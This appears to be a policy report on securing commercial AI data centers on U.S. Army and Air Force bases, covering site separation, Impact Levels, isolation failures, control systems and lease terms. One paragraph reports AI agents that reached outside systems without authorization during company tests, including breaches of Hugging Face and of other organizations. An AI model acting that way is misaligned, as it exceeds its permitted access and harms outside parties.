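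The base has more control over fixed cameras. Its security staff could approve each camera's field of view before the contractor installs it, and have the lessee block out any part of the picture that shows military land. They could also limit how long the lessee keeps recordings.

Construction companies often use drones to track their progress, and on a base those drones could record much more than the building site. The simplest rule is to let the contractor fly only with the base's permission, over an agreed area and with a drone the military has approved, and to require it to give the base a copy of the recordings. If the guards know about every legitimate flight, they can also treat any other drone as a problem immediately.

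### Rooms for intelligence information

Unclassified military computing can run in a well-protected commercial hall. Some classified work needs more protection, and the strictest common rules cover sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources or could reveal them. People may store, use or discuss it only in rooms that an authorized official has approved. The building standard for those rooms is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). If the Army wanted to run work involving this information at Fort Bliss, a locked cage in a shared hall would not be enough.

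Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their draft SL5 standard on ICD 705 and summarize its requirements. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, so a wall cannot stop at a suspended ceiling as it might in an office. Soundproofing must keep people outside from understanding conversations inside. Every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the barrier needs protection. Sensors cover the ways in and detect movement inside, and guards must arrive within a set time after an alarm.

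Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, some of which can reveal the data it is handling. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include shielding the room with metal and treating its power supply so that signals cannot escape along the wires. Government specialists decide how much protection each room needs, and a room can need less if the building has plenty of land around it. The SL5 draft is stricter and expects shielding throughout. It also bans wireless devices and any windows that a safety code doesn't require, and calls for entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorized person inside.

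A computing hall is an unusually difficult room to convert. Many cooling pipes, air ducts, power cables and fiber lines pass through its walls, and each one would need new work. Shielding has to cover the floor as well as the walls, so the owner would have to move the racks and shut down the computers. The approving official would also want to know who had built the original walls. ICD 705 normally requires that a security plan be in place before construction starts and that American companies do the work, preferably with American citizens. If an ordinary crew had built the hall, inspectors might have to open the walls to check that nobody had hidden anything in them.

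Thiergart and colleagues warn that owners cannot add such features at short notice. So before the lessee finishes its drawings, the Army should decide whether its share at Fort Bliss or Dugway might ever include intelligence work. If it isn't sure, it could pay for the parts that are hardest to add later, such as a detached building, full-height walls and a few planned openings for pipes. The shielding and alarms could wait until the Army definitely needed them.

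### What separation does to the schedule

In early December 2026, the U.S. Army had about ten months left to meet its target of starting operations at Fort Bliss by the end of fiscal year 2027. An eight-month wait for a clearance would use up most of that time. Under the early 2026 request, bidders are also expected to plan enough power for the full complex within five years of signing the lease, according to Strategic Partnerships.

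Delay is expensive for investors. A developer that had borrowed $10 billion at 7% would pay about $58 million in interest for each month of delay, while its unused chips lost value. A commercial company is unlikely to accept full vetting for every electrician, particularly if a competitor on private land could avoid it.

A separate road, an extra fence and well-placed screens may cost millions of dollars, but once in place they need not slow construction much, and they work even if no one knows which of the 6,000 workers are dishonest. The slow checks can then apply only to the few hundred people who build or maintain the Army's hall, its power supply and the equipment it shares with the base. If the military has no space in the data center, as in the Air Force's offer, there is even less reason to require clearances, and most of the money should go into the boundary with the base.

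### A technician's visit to two data centers

Suppose a cooling unit fails at 2 a.m. in a data center at Fort Bliss, and the manufacturer sends a technician nobody on the site has met.

In the weakly separated version, the data center is inside the base fence and the Army rents a wing of a commercial hall. The technician needs a base pass. Under the current rules for Fort Bliss' *DoD Sponsored Pass*, a person with a military ID card can sponsor a visitor for round-the-clock access, and one visitor center is open all night. The technician's details match his government ID, as the application requires, so he gets the pass and drives to the data center past a motor pool where a unit is loading vehicles.

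Suppose a technician comes to repair a rooftop cooling unit that also serves the Army's wing of the building. A guard in the lobby reads the work order on the technician's phone and lets him in. He works alone on the roof for three hours, with his phone, his own laptop and a clear view of the base. On his way down he takes a service corridor that runs behind the Army's rooms. He is almost certainly a technician and nothing more. But a spy or saboteur in his place could have photographed a military unit's preparations, left a device in the corridor or damaged the Army's cooling, and the only record would be that he arrived and left.

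In the strongly separated version, the data center is an enclave with a gate on the public road, and the Army has a detached building behind a second fence. The manufacturer of the commercial cooling units has already given the lessee the names and photographs of six technicians. If a unit fails, the guard finds the technician on the list and admits him. The technician never enters the base, screens on the roof block his view of it, and his badge doesn't open the gate to the Army's building.

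Only two of the six technicians have passed the extra checks, and one of them has to come if the failed unit belongs to the Army. He leaves his phone in a locker and uses a laptop that stays on the site. An escort who understands refrigeration watches the repair and records which parts he replaces. The unit stands in a yard outside the secure rooms, so he can fix it without going into them.

These precautions might add an hour or two to the repair, much longer than the servers could run without cooling. The Army's building would therefore need a spare cooling unit that starts automatically. Without one, the staff would be tempted to let in whichever technician could arrive first.

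## Keeping networks, computers and control systems apart

The Army's computers are separate from the commercial data center's only if nothing carries data between them and no single password opens both. This is true whether the machines are in the same room or in different states, so a fence around the Army's building does not separate them. Putting a data center on a base does not by itself connect it to the base's networks, but it makes connections cheap to build, and most of them would save somebody money.

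### How the two sides become connected

The data center and the base may share a fiber-optic cable. Neither side can read the other's data if each uses its own fibers and encrypts what it sends. The greater danger is at the ends of the cable, where one badly configured switch could join two networks that were supposed to be separate. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. They are unsure whether this would keep out the most capable states over long distances.

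A lessee could also save money by running the power and cooling of the whole complex, including the Army's part, from one control room. Shared management software is harder to notice than a shared control room. Cloud companies use such software to start, update and erase thousands of servers from one screen, so anyone who controls the software controls the servers. A separate hall for the Army would add little protection if the lessee managed it with the same software as the commercial halls.

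Staff accounts create a similar problem, because a technician who works on both sides will find a single login convenient, but anyone who steals it could get into both. In 2025 a Dutch security researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, found a flaw in Microsoft's login service that could have let an attacker act as an administrator of almost any organization using it. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Mollema thought Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably unaffected, which is a good argument for giving the Army's computers their own login system.

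The military may also rent time on machines that commercial customers use. The Defense Department allows this for only some of its data.

### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, approves each cloud service for an Impact Level, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out how strictly each service must isolate military data from other customers. Separation can be logical, where software keeps customers apart on shared machines, or physical, where they use different machines.

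| Level | Data it allows | Who may use the service | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the public | Logical |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports military operations | US governments at every level, companies that work for them and, in some cases, other commercial customers | Logical, with proof that it is strong and monitoring for break-ins |
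| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | Logical between federal customers, physical from everyone else |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies, and contractors running Secret systems for them | As at Level 5, on dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work |

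The department merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago, and work above Secret follows different rules. At Level 4, the provider must also be able to give the police one customer's data without exposing the military's. Otherwise, police investigating a commercial customer could seize storage that holds both.

DISA applies physical separation to the servers, the storage, the network between them and the systems that manage them. The separation extends to the room only at Level 6. At Level 5, the military's servers could therefore share a hall and cooling with commercial ones.

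However, reserving a few servers inside a Level 4 service does not make them a Level 5 service. According to InfusionPoints (2024), a consultancy that advises cloud providers, earlier guidance accepted that arrangement for isolated work, but the edition current in mid-2024 no longer listed it as acceptable. A general passage in the 2025 guide says that logical separation can be enough at Level 5, but the specific rule requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. Microsoft describes the rule the same way to its own customers.

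This rule probably bars the Army from running its work at Fort Bliss and Dugway on machines it shares with commercial tenants. The Army reportedly wants its share of the computing for weapons systems and decision-making platforms. Federal law counts a system as a national security system if it is integral to a weapon or serves the command and control of forces, and DISA requires Level 5 or higher for such systems.

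#### What has changed since January 2025

The table gives the rules as of January 2025, when DISA said its Level 5 separation rule was under review. A July 2025 update stopped military customers from requesting Level 5 for systems that are not national security systems, according to *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026) by Armis, which sells security software to the government. DISA issued another edition on 30 June 2026.

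The June edition changes who may work on these services. It treats everyone at the provider with access to the information systems as an administrator, and at Levels 4 to 6 it requires them to have a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government uses for Secret clearances. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) explains that escorts remain acceptable for people with no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery drivers, but cannot replace vetting for anyone who can log in or give technical support. The rule is a sensible response to the failure of Microsoft's digital escorts. It also makes sharing staff harder, because a lessee that used one team for both sides would have to put the whole team through these investigations, and the government controls how long they take.

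A 50-year lease will outlast any edition of these rules. The Impact Levels build on FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving cloud services, which will accept no new certifications under its current version after 11 June 2027. The Fort Bliss data center is supposed to begin operating by the end of September 2027. A lease should therefore require the lessee to follow the rules in force at the time.

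The Army, not the lessee, decides which level its data needs. Under a Pentagon memorandum of July 2025, the military unit that uses a cloud service must put its data at the right level and ensure that the contract states what each party expects of the others, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

It is less clear whether a leased data center counts as part of the base. DISA calls a facility "on-premises" if it is on property that the department owns or controls, as the Fort Bliss plot is. But the definition also requires the department's own personnel and security policies to control the site directly, and a lessee would run the Fort Bliss site. It is safer to assume that a commercial data center on base land must meet the same conditions as one in a business park.

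### How software keeps customers apart

A program called a hypervisor divides one server into several virtual machines, each of which looks like a complete computer to the customer using it. The hypervisor gives each one its own share of the memory and blocks it from reading the rest. Containers use fewer computing resources, but customers' programs share one operating system, so an attacker has fewer barriers to get through.

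AI chips need similar treatment. Providers often assign a whole chip to one customer, though some chips can be divided into sections, each with its own memory. The chips that train a large model also exchange data over very fast links, which the provider has to separate too. Before a chip goes to the next customer, the provider must clear its memory. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that on some chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left behind, including parts of an AI chatbot's answers.

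Encryption protects data in storage or on a cable, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted in the server's memory and decrypting it only inside the processor, so the hypervisor and the provider's staff cannot read it. Before sending anything secret, the customer can check a signed report from the chip that identifies the software running on it.

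This protection is less complete on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips it depends partly on the server's main processor, so a flaw in the processor could also expose the AI chip. They add that current designs cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. An AI company could ask manufacturers to fix these weaknesses, but new hardware features take years to develop.

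#### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers and attackers have repeatedly found ways through these barriers:

| Made public | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Flaws in VMware's software let someone who controlled a virtual machine break out into the server. Attackers were already using them. | VMware's owner, Broadcom, issued updates. |
| July 2025 | The security firm Wiz found that a malicious container could take over a server through Nvidia software that connects containers to AI chips. | Nvidia issued an update. |
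| July 2025 | University of Toronto researchers altered another user's data in an Nvidia chip's memory, cutting an AI model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. | Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which can slow AI work by up to 10%. |
| September 2025 | Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a virtual machine could read secrets from the software running it on AMD and some older Intel processors. | Linux developers added a fix that usually costs about 1% of speed. |
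| October 2025 | American researchers attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. This also undermined the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. | There is no complete fix, because the manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. |
| January 2026 | The German research center CISPA described a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of a server tamper with a protected virtual machine. | AMD issued updates. |

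Attackers are known to have used only the VMware flaws, and updates fixed most of the others. Logical separation is therefore reasonable for moderately sensitive data if the lessee installs updates quickly. The Army could not install them itself on rented machines, so it would depend on the lessee to do so promptly.

The October attack matters most for a data center on a base because it required someone to handle the server. Guards, locked cabinets and checks on technicians protect against it even where the chip does not, so physical security strengthens the logical separation in this case.

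Some tenants will also run AI agents, programs that use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without authorization. OpenAI concluded that agents in one of its security tests had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Neither case began with an outside hacker, so a lessee cannot assume that a reputable tenant's work is harmless. The lessee should restrict what these agents can connect to and keep them off any machine the military uses.

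### One-way links and guarded gateways

Some information has to move between networks with different classification levels. An Army hall that handled Secret data would still need software updates, maps and new AI models from outside. The safest way to bring them in is a one-way link, often called a data diode. It has a light transmitter on the less sensitive side and a receiver on the more sensitive side. It has no equipment for sending anything back, so a hacker cannot reverse it by changing a setting.

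In an ordinary file transfer, the receiving computer confirms that everything arrived. A one-way link cannot carry that confirmation, so the sending computer adds extra data for correcting errors or sends the file more than once. This is slower but still practical. At 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte AI model would take about 13 minutes to cross, so the Army could still keep the models on isolated systems up to date.

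A one-way link into a network prevents data from leaking out, but it does not stop a harmful file from getting in. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area until automated checks and a person have cleared it. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect data a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt an AI model, so this screening would be weakest for the material that an AI data center imports most.

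Sending information out of a classified network is harder. The information normally passes through a guarded gateway, which the department calls a cross-domain solution. The gateway checks that the sender has permission, that the file is an allowed type and that its classification label permits release. It then removes hidden content, often by rebuilding the file in a simpler format, and records the transfer. For sensitive material, a person may also have to read the file before it leaves. The National Security Agency oversees the list of approved gateways, so a lessee could not use one of its own design without approval.

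Gateways work well for short messages in a fixed format, such as a position report with ten fields. They are much less useful for transferring an AI model, because its weights are billions of numbers and no inspector can tell whether they contain traces of secret training data. A model that the Army trained on Secret data should stay on the Secret side, but its short answers could pass through a gateway after review.

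Commercial tenants don't need to exchange data with the Army's classified network, so there should be no gateway between them. But users of the Army's unclassified cloud work have to reach it from the military's ordinary network, and the department sends that traffic through its own access points. Before approving a service at Level 4 or 5, DISA considers whether the provider's internet connection could become a back door into the military network. The service must also keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict.

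### The cooling controller

A cooling controller is a small computer that reads temperatures and adjusts pumps, fans and chillers. It may be the easiest path between the two sides of the complex, because it can serve every hall and its manufacturer may have a remote connection to it. It may also stay in use for 15 years or more, long after its software updates have stopped. An intruder who took over the controller might overheat the Army's servers even without access to the data on them. If the controller were also linked to the base's utility controls, the intruder might be able to reach those too.

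The American Security Project reports that data centers buy their cooling controllers, building management systems and fire controls from a few vendors whose supply chains are hard to examine. It adds that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses when testing industrial control systems. In April 2026, NERC, the electricity reliability body, was still watching for Iranian threats to the controllers used on the power grid.

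#### What the department requires of its own buildings

NAVFAC's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023) contains the department's design criteria for these systems. It tells designers not to provide remote access, to reduce equipment's dependence on the network, and to keep the building running as well as possible during a failure. It also covers protecting the controls physically and giving backup equipment independent controls.

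The criteria describe four ways to connect a critical building's controls to a less critical system: direct wiring, a hardware gateway, a firewall or a data diode. Direct wiring is the most limited, since each wire carries one fixed signal, such as "on" or "off". A hardware gateway translates a chosen set of values between the two systems. A firewall allows ordinary network traffic according to rules, which makes it flexible but easier to misconfigure.

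Direct wiring would suit the emergency power that the Army's November request requires. One wire could signal that the grid had failed, and another that the developer's plant was ready. A hacker who took over the plant might send a false signal, but could not use the wire to explore the base's network. The base's energy staff might want to see how much power the plant was producing. A data diode could send them this data without giving anyone who broke into their computers a way to control the turbines.

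#### Whether the rules reach the lessee

These criteria cover the department's own projects and, "where appropriate", work for other customers. Like the antiterrorism standard for buildings, they probably do not cover a lessee's equipment unless the lease applies them.

USACE's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026), a bulletin from the Army Corps of Engineers, states that the department requires its risk management process for all control systems. Its criteria are mandatory for the Corps' Civil Works projects, such as dams and locks, even if an outside sponsor pays. But the bulletin applies to systems that the Corps designs or builds, and Carlyle would do that work at Fort Bliss. An Air Force memorandum on the same risk (Department of the Air Force, 2026) is also a poor fit, because it addresses the control systems that the department's civil engineers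 need to run bases, and those engineers would not run a private data center.

No general federal standard fills the gap. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but the American Security Project noted in June 2026 that nobody had produced them.

The result could be a shared system in which the base's own meters and switches have to meet the department's requirements, but the plant controls connected to them might not have to. The rules for vetting staff could leave a similar gap. An engineer who plugs a laptop into the cooling controller has electronic access to an important system, but the June 2026 vetting rule might not apply if the controller is outside the cloud service that DISA approved.

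The lease could close both gaps by listing the requirements in full. It should not just cite the criteria by number, because the published copy of the 2023 edition is stamped "cancelled" even though the Corps still required that edition in February 2026. The most important requirements would be separate controllers for the Army's cooling, no permanent remote connection for any manufacturer, and the ability to run pumps and chillers by hand.

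### Three designs for the military's share

Suppose the Army receives 5 of the first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss. The real share is not public, but 5 megawatts is enough for a serious AI system. The Army could rent capacity on the lessee's shared machines, use a dedicated hall in a commercial building, or use a separate building with its own power and network.

| | Shared machines | Dedicated hall | Separate building |
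|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level it could probably support | 4 | 5, or 6 if the hall is approved for Secret work | 6, or higher if built and approved for it |
| A tenant breaks out of a virtual machine | The tenant may reach Army data on the same server | The server holds no Army data | The server holds no Army data |
| A thief steals a lessee administrator's login | The thief may control the Army's virtual machines | The Army is safe only if the hall has its own accounts and management software | The login does not work on the Army's systems |
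| An intruder stops the commercial cooling | The Army's work stops unless it can move elsewhere | The servers may overheat within minutes if the hall shares the cooling | The Army's servers keep running |

**Shared machines** are the cheapest design because the Army pays only for what it uses, and the lessee can sell the rest. At a rough price of $40 million per megawatt, including chips, 5 megawatts of reserved equipment would cost about $200 million. If the Army used 40% of it on average, $120 million worth would sit idle in either of the other designs. Shared machines would suit public websites, routine logistics and research with unclassified data, but not the weapons work the Army has said it wants to do.

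**A dedicated hall** keeps other customers off the Army's servers. The department can treat it as "virtually on-premises" and connect it directly to the military network if the hardware and the systems that manage it serve only the department. The servers must be in a separate room or cage, or at least in locked cabinets with closed sides. DISA also requires electronic entry records, cameras and an intrusion alarm, and strongly recommends that the department operate its own cameras and motion sensors inside. None of these conditions requires separate cooling, so a hall that meets them all could still shut down if someone broke into the controls for the building next to it.

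**A separate building** avoids most of these problems and gives the commercial halls a better claim to protection under the law of war. But small buildings need proportionally more spare equipment. A building that needed 6 megawatts, including cooling, might have three 3-megawatt generators, one of them a spare, which is 50% more capacity than it needs. A large complex that needed 40 generators could keep four spares, or only 10% extra. The separate building also needs its own vetted staff. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, so a rule that two people must always be present requires about ten.

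The separation would end if the lessee later began running the building from its ordinary control room to save money. The Army would have to check for new connections throughout the lease, particularly after repairs and changes of contractor.

The Army could use different designs for different work. It could rent shared capacity for data at Levels 2 and 4 and put the weapons and command systems in a separate building, which could need less than 5 megawatts if it held nothing else. A dedicated hall would be a reasonable second choice for Level 5 work that could move quickly to another site. If the Army chose the hall, it should spend any extra money first on separate cooling and controls, because the Level 5 rules already require separate servers.

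## Inspection rights, lease conditions and the dispute in Congress

Separate networks, cooling and staff protect the military only while the lessee keeps them separate. The military will sometimes need to enter and check this during a lease of 25 or 50 years, and its right to do so will come mostly from the lease. No signed lease for any of the bases on offer is public, and most public accounts of the planned terms cover rent, electricity and land. It is therefore unknown how many of the rights described in this section the Army and the Air Force will obtain.

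### What the law already gives the landlord

Section 2667, the leasing statute, lets the secretary of a military department lease land on whatever terms the secretary thinks will promote the national defense or the public interest. The services could therefore demand inspections, limits on tenants and a duty to report break-ins without a new law, but the statute does not require them to. Its main safeguard is the right to revoke the lease, which the secretary can waive.

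The installation commander also has powers that do not depend on the lease. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's decision to take away the badge of Rachel Brawner, a cook who worked for a private company at a naval gun factory in Washington. The Navy said only that she did not meet its security requirements, and gave her no hearing. The company's contract also required it to employ only people who met those requirements. A commander could bar a data center technician in much the same way. Returning to a base after being barred is a federal crime punishable by up to six months in prison.

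This power may extend to a data center outside the fence. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Court applied the same trespass law to a protester beside a public highway that crosses Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He was outside the closed part of the base but still on land under the commander's authority. A court might treat a building that a company has leased for decades differently from a strip of road, so the lease should state that the commander's orders apply across the whole plot.

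The law makes it much easier for a base to keep people out than to search a leased computing hall. Guards can search a truck at the gate as a condition of entry, but the hall is a private workplace, and under the Fourth Amendment the government generally needs a warrant or consent to search one. The lease can include the lessee's advance consent. Without it, a commander who suspected that a hall contained a hidden radio might have to obtain a warrant or the lessee's consent before searching.

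Tenants pose a further legal problem because they sign contracts with the lessee, not the government. The lease therefore has to require the lessee to include the same conditions in its contracts with tenants and subcontractors, and to turn away anyone who refuses to accept them.

### The rights a lease needs

#### Entry and inspection

Scheduled visits are best for equipment that takes time to test. The Army's November request already includes one, the yearly test of the developer's emergency power. Unannounced visits are better for finding things that someone could remove beforehand, such as a cable joining two networks. A reasonable clause might allow two full inspections a year, unannounced visits to entrances and shared plant rooms at any time, and immediate entry when the commander has evidence of danger.

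Paperwork is a poor substitute for an on-site inspection. The security plan that Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 mentioned neither its operations in China nor any foreign engineers, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed its digital escort program. Either way, an inspector who spent a day beside the escorts would probably have noticed the engineers in China.

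The right to inspect does little good if nobody on the base understands chillers or network switches. The lease could require the lessee to pay for an independent engineering firm but let the commander choose it, so that the firm has no reason to be lenient with the lessee.

#### Records and equipment lists

To identify equipment that does not belong in the building, an inspector first needs a list of what is supposed to be there. The list should give each item's maker, model, serial number, software version and location, and any connection its manufacturer can use from outside. Logs should show who entered each room, who connected remotely and who changed the settings of the facility control systems.

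How long the lessee keeps the logs matters as much as what they contain. The Chinese hackers in the Littleton utility stayed for ten months, so logs covering only the last 90 days could not have recorded how they got in. Two years of records would cost little to store. A copy should be kept where the lessee's administrators cannot alter it, because one of them may be the culprit.

The Air Force needs a less extensive equipment list than the Army because it plans no computing of its own in the buildings. It could limit the list to cameras, radios, control systems and anything connected to the base. The Army would want a complete list for its own hall and the equipment that supports it.

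#### Owners, tenants and subcontractors

The government's foreign-ownership test may never apply to a lessee that does no classified work, so the lease has to include its own. It could require the lessee to report any foreign investor with a stake of 5% or more, the threshold in the government's questionnaire, and to get approval before selling the company or the lease. Investment firms often plan to sell a building within ten years, so the Army could be landlord to several different owners before a 50-year lease ended.

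Approving every cloud customer would be impractical, because a large provider has thousands and new ones can open accounts in minutes. The military could instead approve the few tenants that bring their own equipment and the subcontractors that enter shared areas. For customers who only use the computers remotely, the lessee could check identities and refuse those from a list of countries.

In December 2025, Congress banned "direct or indirect access" to the Pentagon's cloud systems by people from four adversary countries, ProPublica reports. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft's engineers in China never typed the commands themselves. A lease could use the same wording to restrict access to the commercial building's cooling, power and doors, which are not part of the Pentagon's cloud.

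#### Incident reports

Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must report a cyber incident within 72 hours. A purely commercial lessee may have no such duty to the base. The lease could require it to report an armed intruder, suspected sabotage or an unexplained drone within an hour, and an unknown device or a break-in to the control systems within a day. It should also require reports of failed attempts, since someone who fails to get in one way may try another.

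Companies have reasons not to report incidents, including embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits, so the duty to report needs a penalty. In 2024 the committee that reviews foreign investment disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking a security agreement. The company had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly.

The base should also have a duty to pass warnings to the lessee. If the Army learned that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit chiller technicians, the warning would probably be classified, so at least one manager at the lessee would need a clearance to receive it.

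#### Government control in an emergency

The published terms on emergencies mainly concern electricity. A security emergency could require a commander to close the data center's gate, stop deliveries, evacuate the site or cut its connections to the base, but neither the Army's claim to backup power nor the Air Force's right of first refusal would allow any of these steps.

Seizing the commercial servers for military use would be a much larger step. The government would probably owe compensation, and an AI company might refuse to rent space where it could lose its computers in a crisis. Seizure would also give an enemy a better argument that the whole site had a military purpose. A narrow clause would serve the government and the company better. It could list the orders a commander may give and let them lapse after three days unless a more senior official renews them. It could also have the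 lessee's operators carry out the orders where possible, because a soldier who switched off the wrong pump could destroy more equipment than an intruder.

#### Termination

Banks would not lend billions of dollars on a lease that the military could revoke at will. But if the secretary waives that right completely, the service would have to keep the data center on its base even if the threat changed. The government could still take the land back through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, but it would have to pay fair compensation.

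A better lease would let the service end it without payment if the lessee hid a foreign owner, refused an inspection or repeatedly concealed break-ins. If the lessee had done nothing wrong but a new mission at the base made the data center too dangerous to keep nearby, the service could still end the lease but would pay an agreed price. At roughly $40 million per megawatt, including chips, a 100-megawatt data center costs about $4 billion. The owner could take the chips elsewhere, but the cost of the rest would still make any secretary hesitate to end the lease.

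Most breaches are too small to justify ending a project of that size, and a lessee would know it, so the commander also needs milder remedies, such as fines, the removal of a worker or device, or a halt to construction. Lenders normally ask for notice and time to fix a breach before they lose their collateral. Sixty days to fix a breach might be reasonable for a late report but not for a live connection into the base's network, so the commander should be able to order an immediate disconnection while the slower process continues.

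A bankrupt lessee could not pay to remove the data center, so the lease should require a bond at the start to cover the cost.

### Inspecting a hall without reading its data

Customers rent computing on the promise that outsiders will not see their work. A hospital may be legally required to protect its records, and an AI company would not want an official to learn how it connects its chips. If an inspection clause drove these customers away, the project would have no revenue.

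The lessee could not lawfully hand over some information, even if the lease required it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer cloud services to the public from giving the government a customer's files, messages or account records without the customer's consent or a legal order. The Act matters less where the lessee only rents out space, because the lessee then has no access to the data on the tenant's machines.

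Fortunately, most of what threatens the base is visible without reading any data. Cameras, antennas, unexplained cables and strangers in the plant room are all on the outside of the servers. For the servers themselves, an inspection might go like this:

1. The inspector arrives with the equipment list and chooses racks at random that morning, so that nobody can prepare them.
2. The tenant's own technician opens each rack while the inspector compares serial numbers and circuit boards with the list and with photographs of genuine parts. The inspector brings no phone or storage device.
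3. Where the chips support it, each machine produces a signed report identifying the software it started with. The inspector compares this with an approved version without seeing the customer's work.
4. For a few servers, the tenant moves the work elsewhere and erases the machine. A laboratory can then take it apart.

Inspecting a random sample of servers would show whether the lessee was following a rule on suppliers, but it would rarely catch one planted device. Suppose a hall contains 10,000 servers and 1% of them have a banned circuit board. An inspector who examines 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the board is recognizable. If a spy has altered a single server, the same inspection has a 3% chance of including it.

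A planted device usually has to send its information somewhere. Equipment at the site's outside connections could record where traffic goes and how much there is, without reading its contents. The government would learn something about the customers even from these records, so the independent firm should hold them and tell the commander only about suspected breaches.

Inspectors are themselves a risk, because people who can enter every hall and see every equipment list would be valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors should work in pairs and go through the same vetting as the people they inspect.

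### The two executive orders of 2025

The government briefly had security terms for AI sites on federal land. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, would have required companies leasing sites for frontier AI data centers to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering the buildings, equipment and model weights. The companies would also have had to disclose who was financing the project and let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute evaluate models from the site for national security risks.

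President Trump's Executive Order 14318, which replaced that order in July, makes leases of military land subject to security and force protection, but only in general terms. It sets no standard for protecting model weights, requires no disclosure of investors and provides for no evaluation of models.

| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the site | Federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security | A general condition that the military considers security and force protection |
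| Model weights | Covered by the standards | No specific term |
| Investors | Disclosure to the government | No specific term |
| Testing of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No specific term |

The text of the January order was stricter, but much of its force depended on standards that officials had yet to choose or write, and no company signed a lease under it. The July order allows the Army and the Air Force to be just as strict. But their negotiators also want private money, and when a bidder objects to a condition, they can no longer say that the president requires it of everyone.

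### Escobar's questions about Fort Bliss

In her letter of 21 May 2026, Escobar (2026) asked the Secretary of the Army for a classified briefing on the threats to the Fort Bliss data center, its weaknesses and the planned protections. She mentioned recent attacks on American energy infrastructure and wanted the Army to determine whether the site would create a "soft target". She also urged the Army and Carlyle to slow down and reconsider the location.

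Escobar acknowledged that the Army and Carlyle had met her office and held a public listening session, but complained that consultation means little once the main decisions have been made. The Army still described energy, water and other details as too preliminary to discuss, yet it planned to finish the environmental review within the year. She argued that a meaningful review would need most of those details first. A security assessment would also need such details, because nobody can judge a shared substation or a line of sight from the roof without a design.

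The Army had expected resistance, and its notice told developers to plan local outreach to "assess local sentiment and any risks or opposition", according to *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases* (Nieberg, 2026). The instruction treats opposition as a risk to the project and gives residents no say over the security terms.

A letter from one member of Congress does not bind the Army. Even if the Army briefed Escobar, the briefing would be secret, so residents would not learn from it how safe the site was. The Army could, without revealing any weakness, publish a short summary of who would guard the site, how often inspectors would visit and whether the force protection assessment had changed the plan.

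### Garamendi's certification

Two annual defense bills matter for these leases: the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy, and the defense appropriations bill, which funds the Pentagon. In June 2026 Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, drafted an amendment to the House authorization bill that would have given Congress detailed information about each data center before the Pentagon agreed to it.

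Under Garamendi's text, the defense secretary could not sign a lease, license or permit for a commercial data center without sending the House and Senate armed services committees a certification at least 90 days earlier. To sign at Fort Bliss on 31 December 2026, for example, the secretary would have had to send it by 2 October. The services must already report large leases to Congress before signing, but this amendment would have required much more:

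- a detailed description of the military's use of the data center, the programs that would depend on it, and the limits on commercial use
- an assessment of physical security, hardware and software from "foreign entities of concern", and the vetting of workers during construction and operation
- a plan to keep the base running if the data center failed or caused a power cut, including a ban on drawing the base's emergency power without the commander's written permission
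- assessments of energy, water, noise, light and interference with training, and a certification that the military would not reasonably need the land for 50 years.

The list would have made the service answer most of the important questions while it could still change the plan. But it would also have required the secretary to determine that the data center "poses no risk to national defense", a standard that no large building next to a base meets. No secretary could honestly have certified that, so any signature would have been a formality. Congress would have learned more from a requirement to describe the remaining risk and explain why it was acceptable.

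The amendment also fits the Air Force's projects poorly, because it calls for the operational military use of a facility that may have none. A service that felt obliged to find such a use might move military work into a commercial building, making it a more valuable target.

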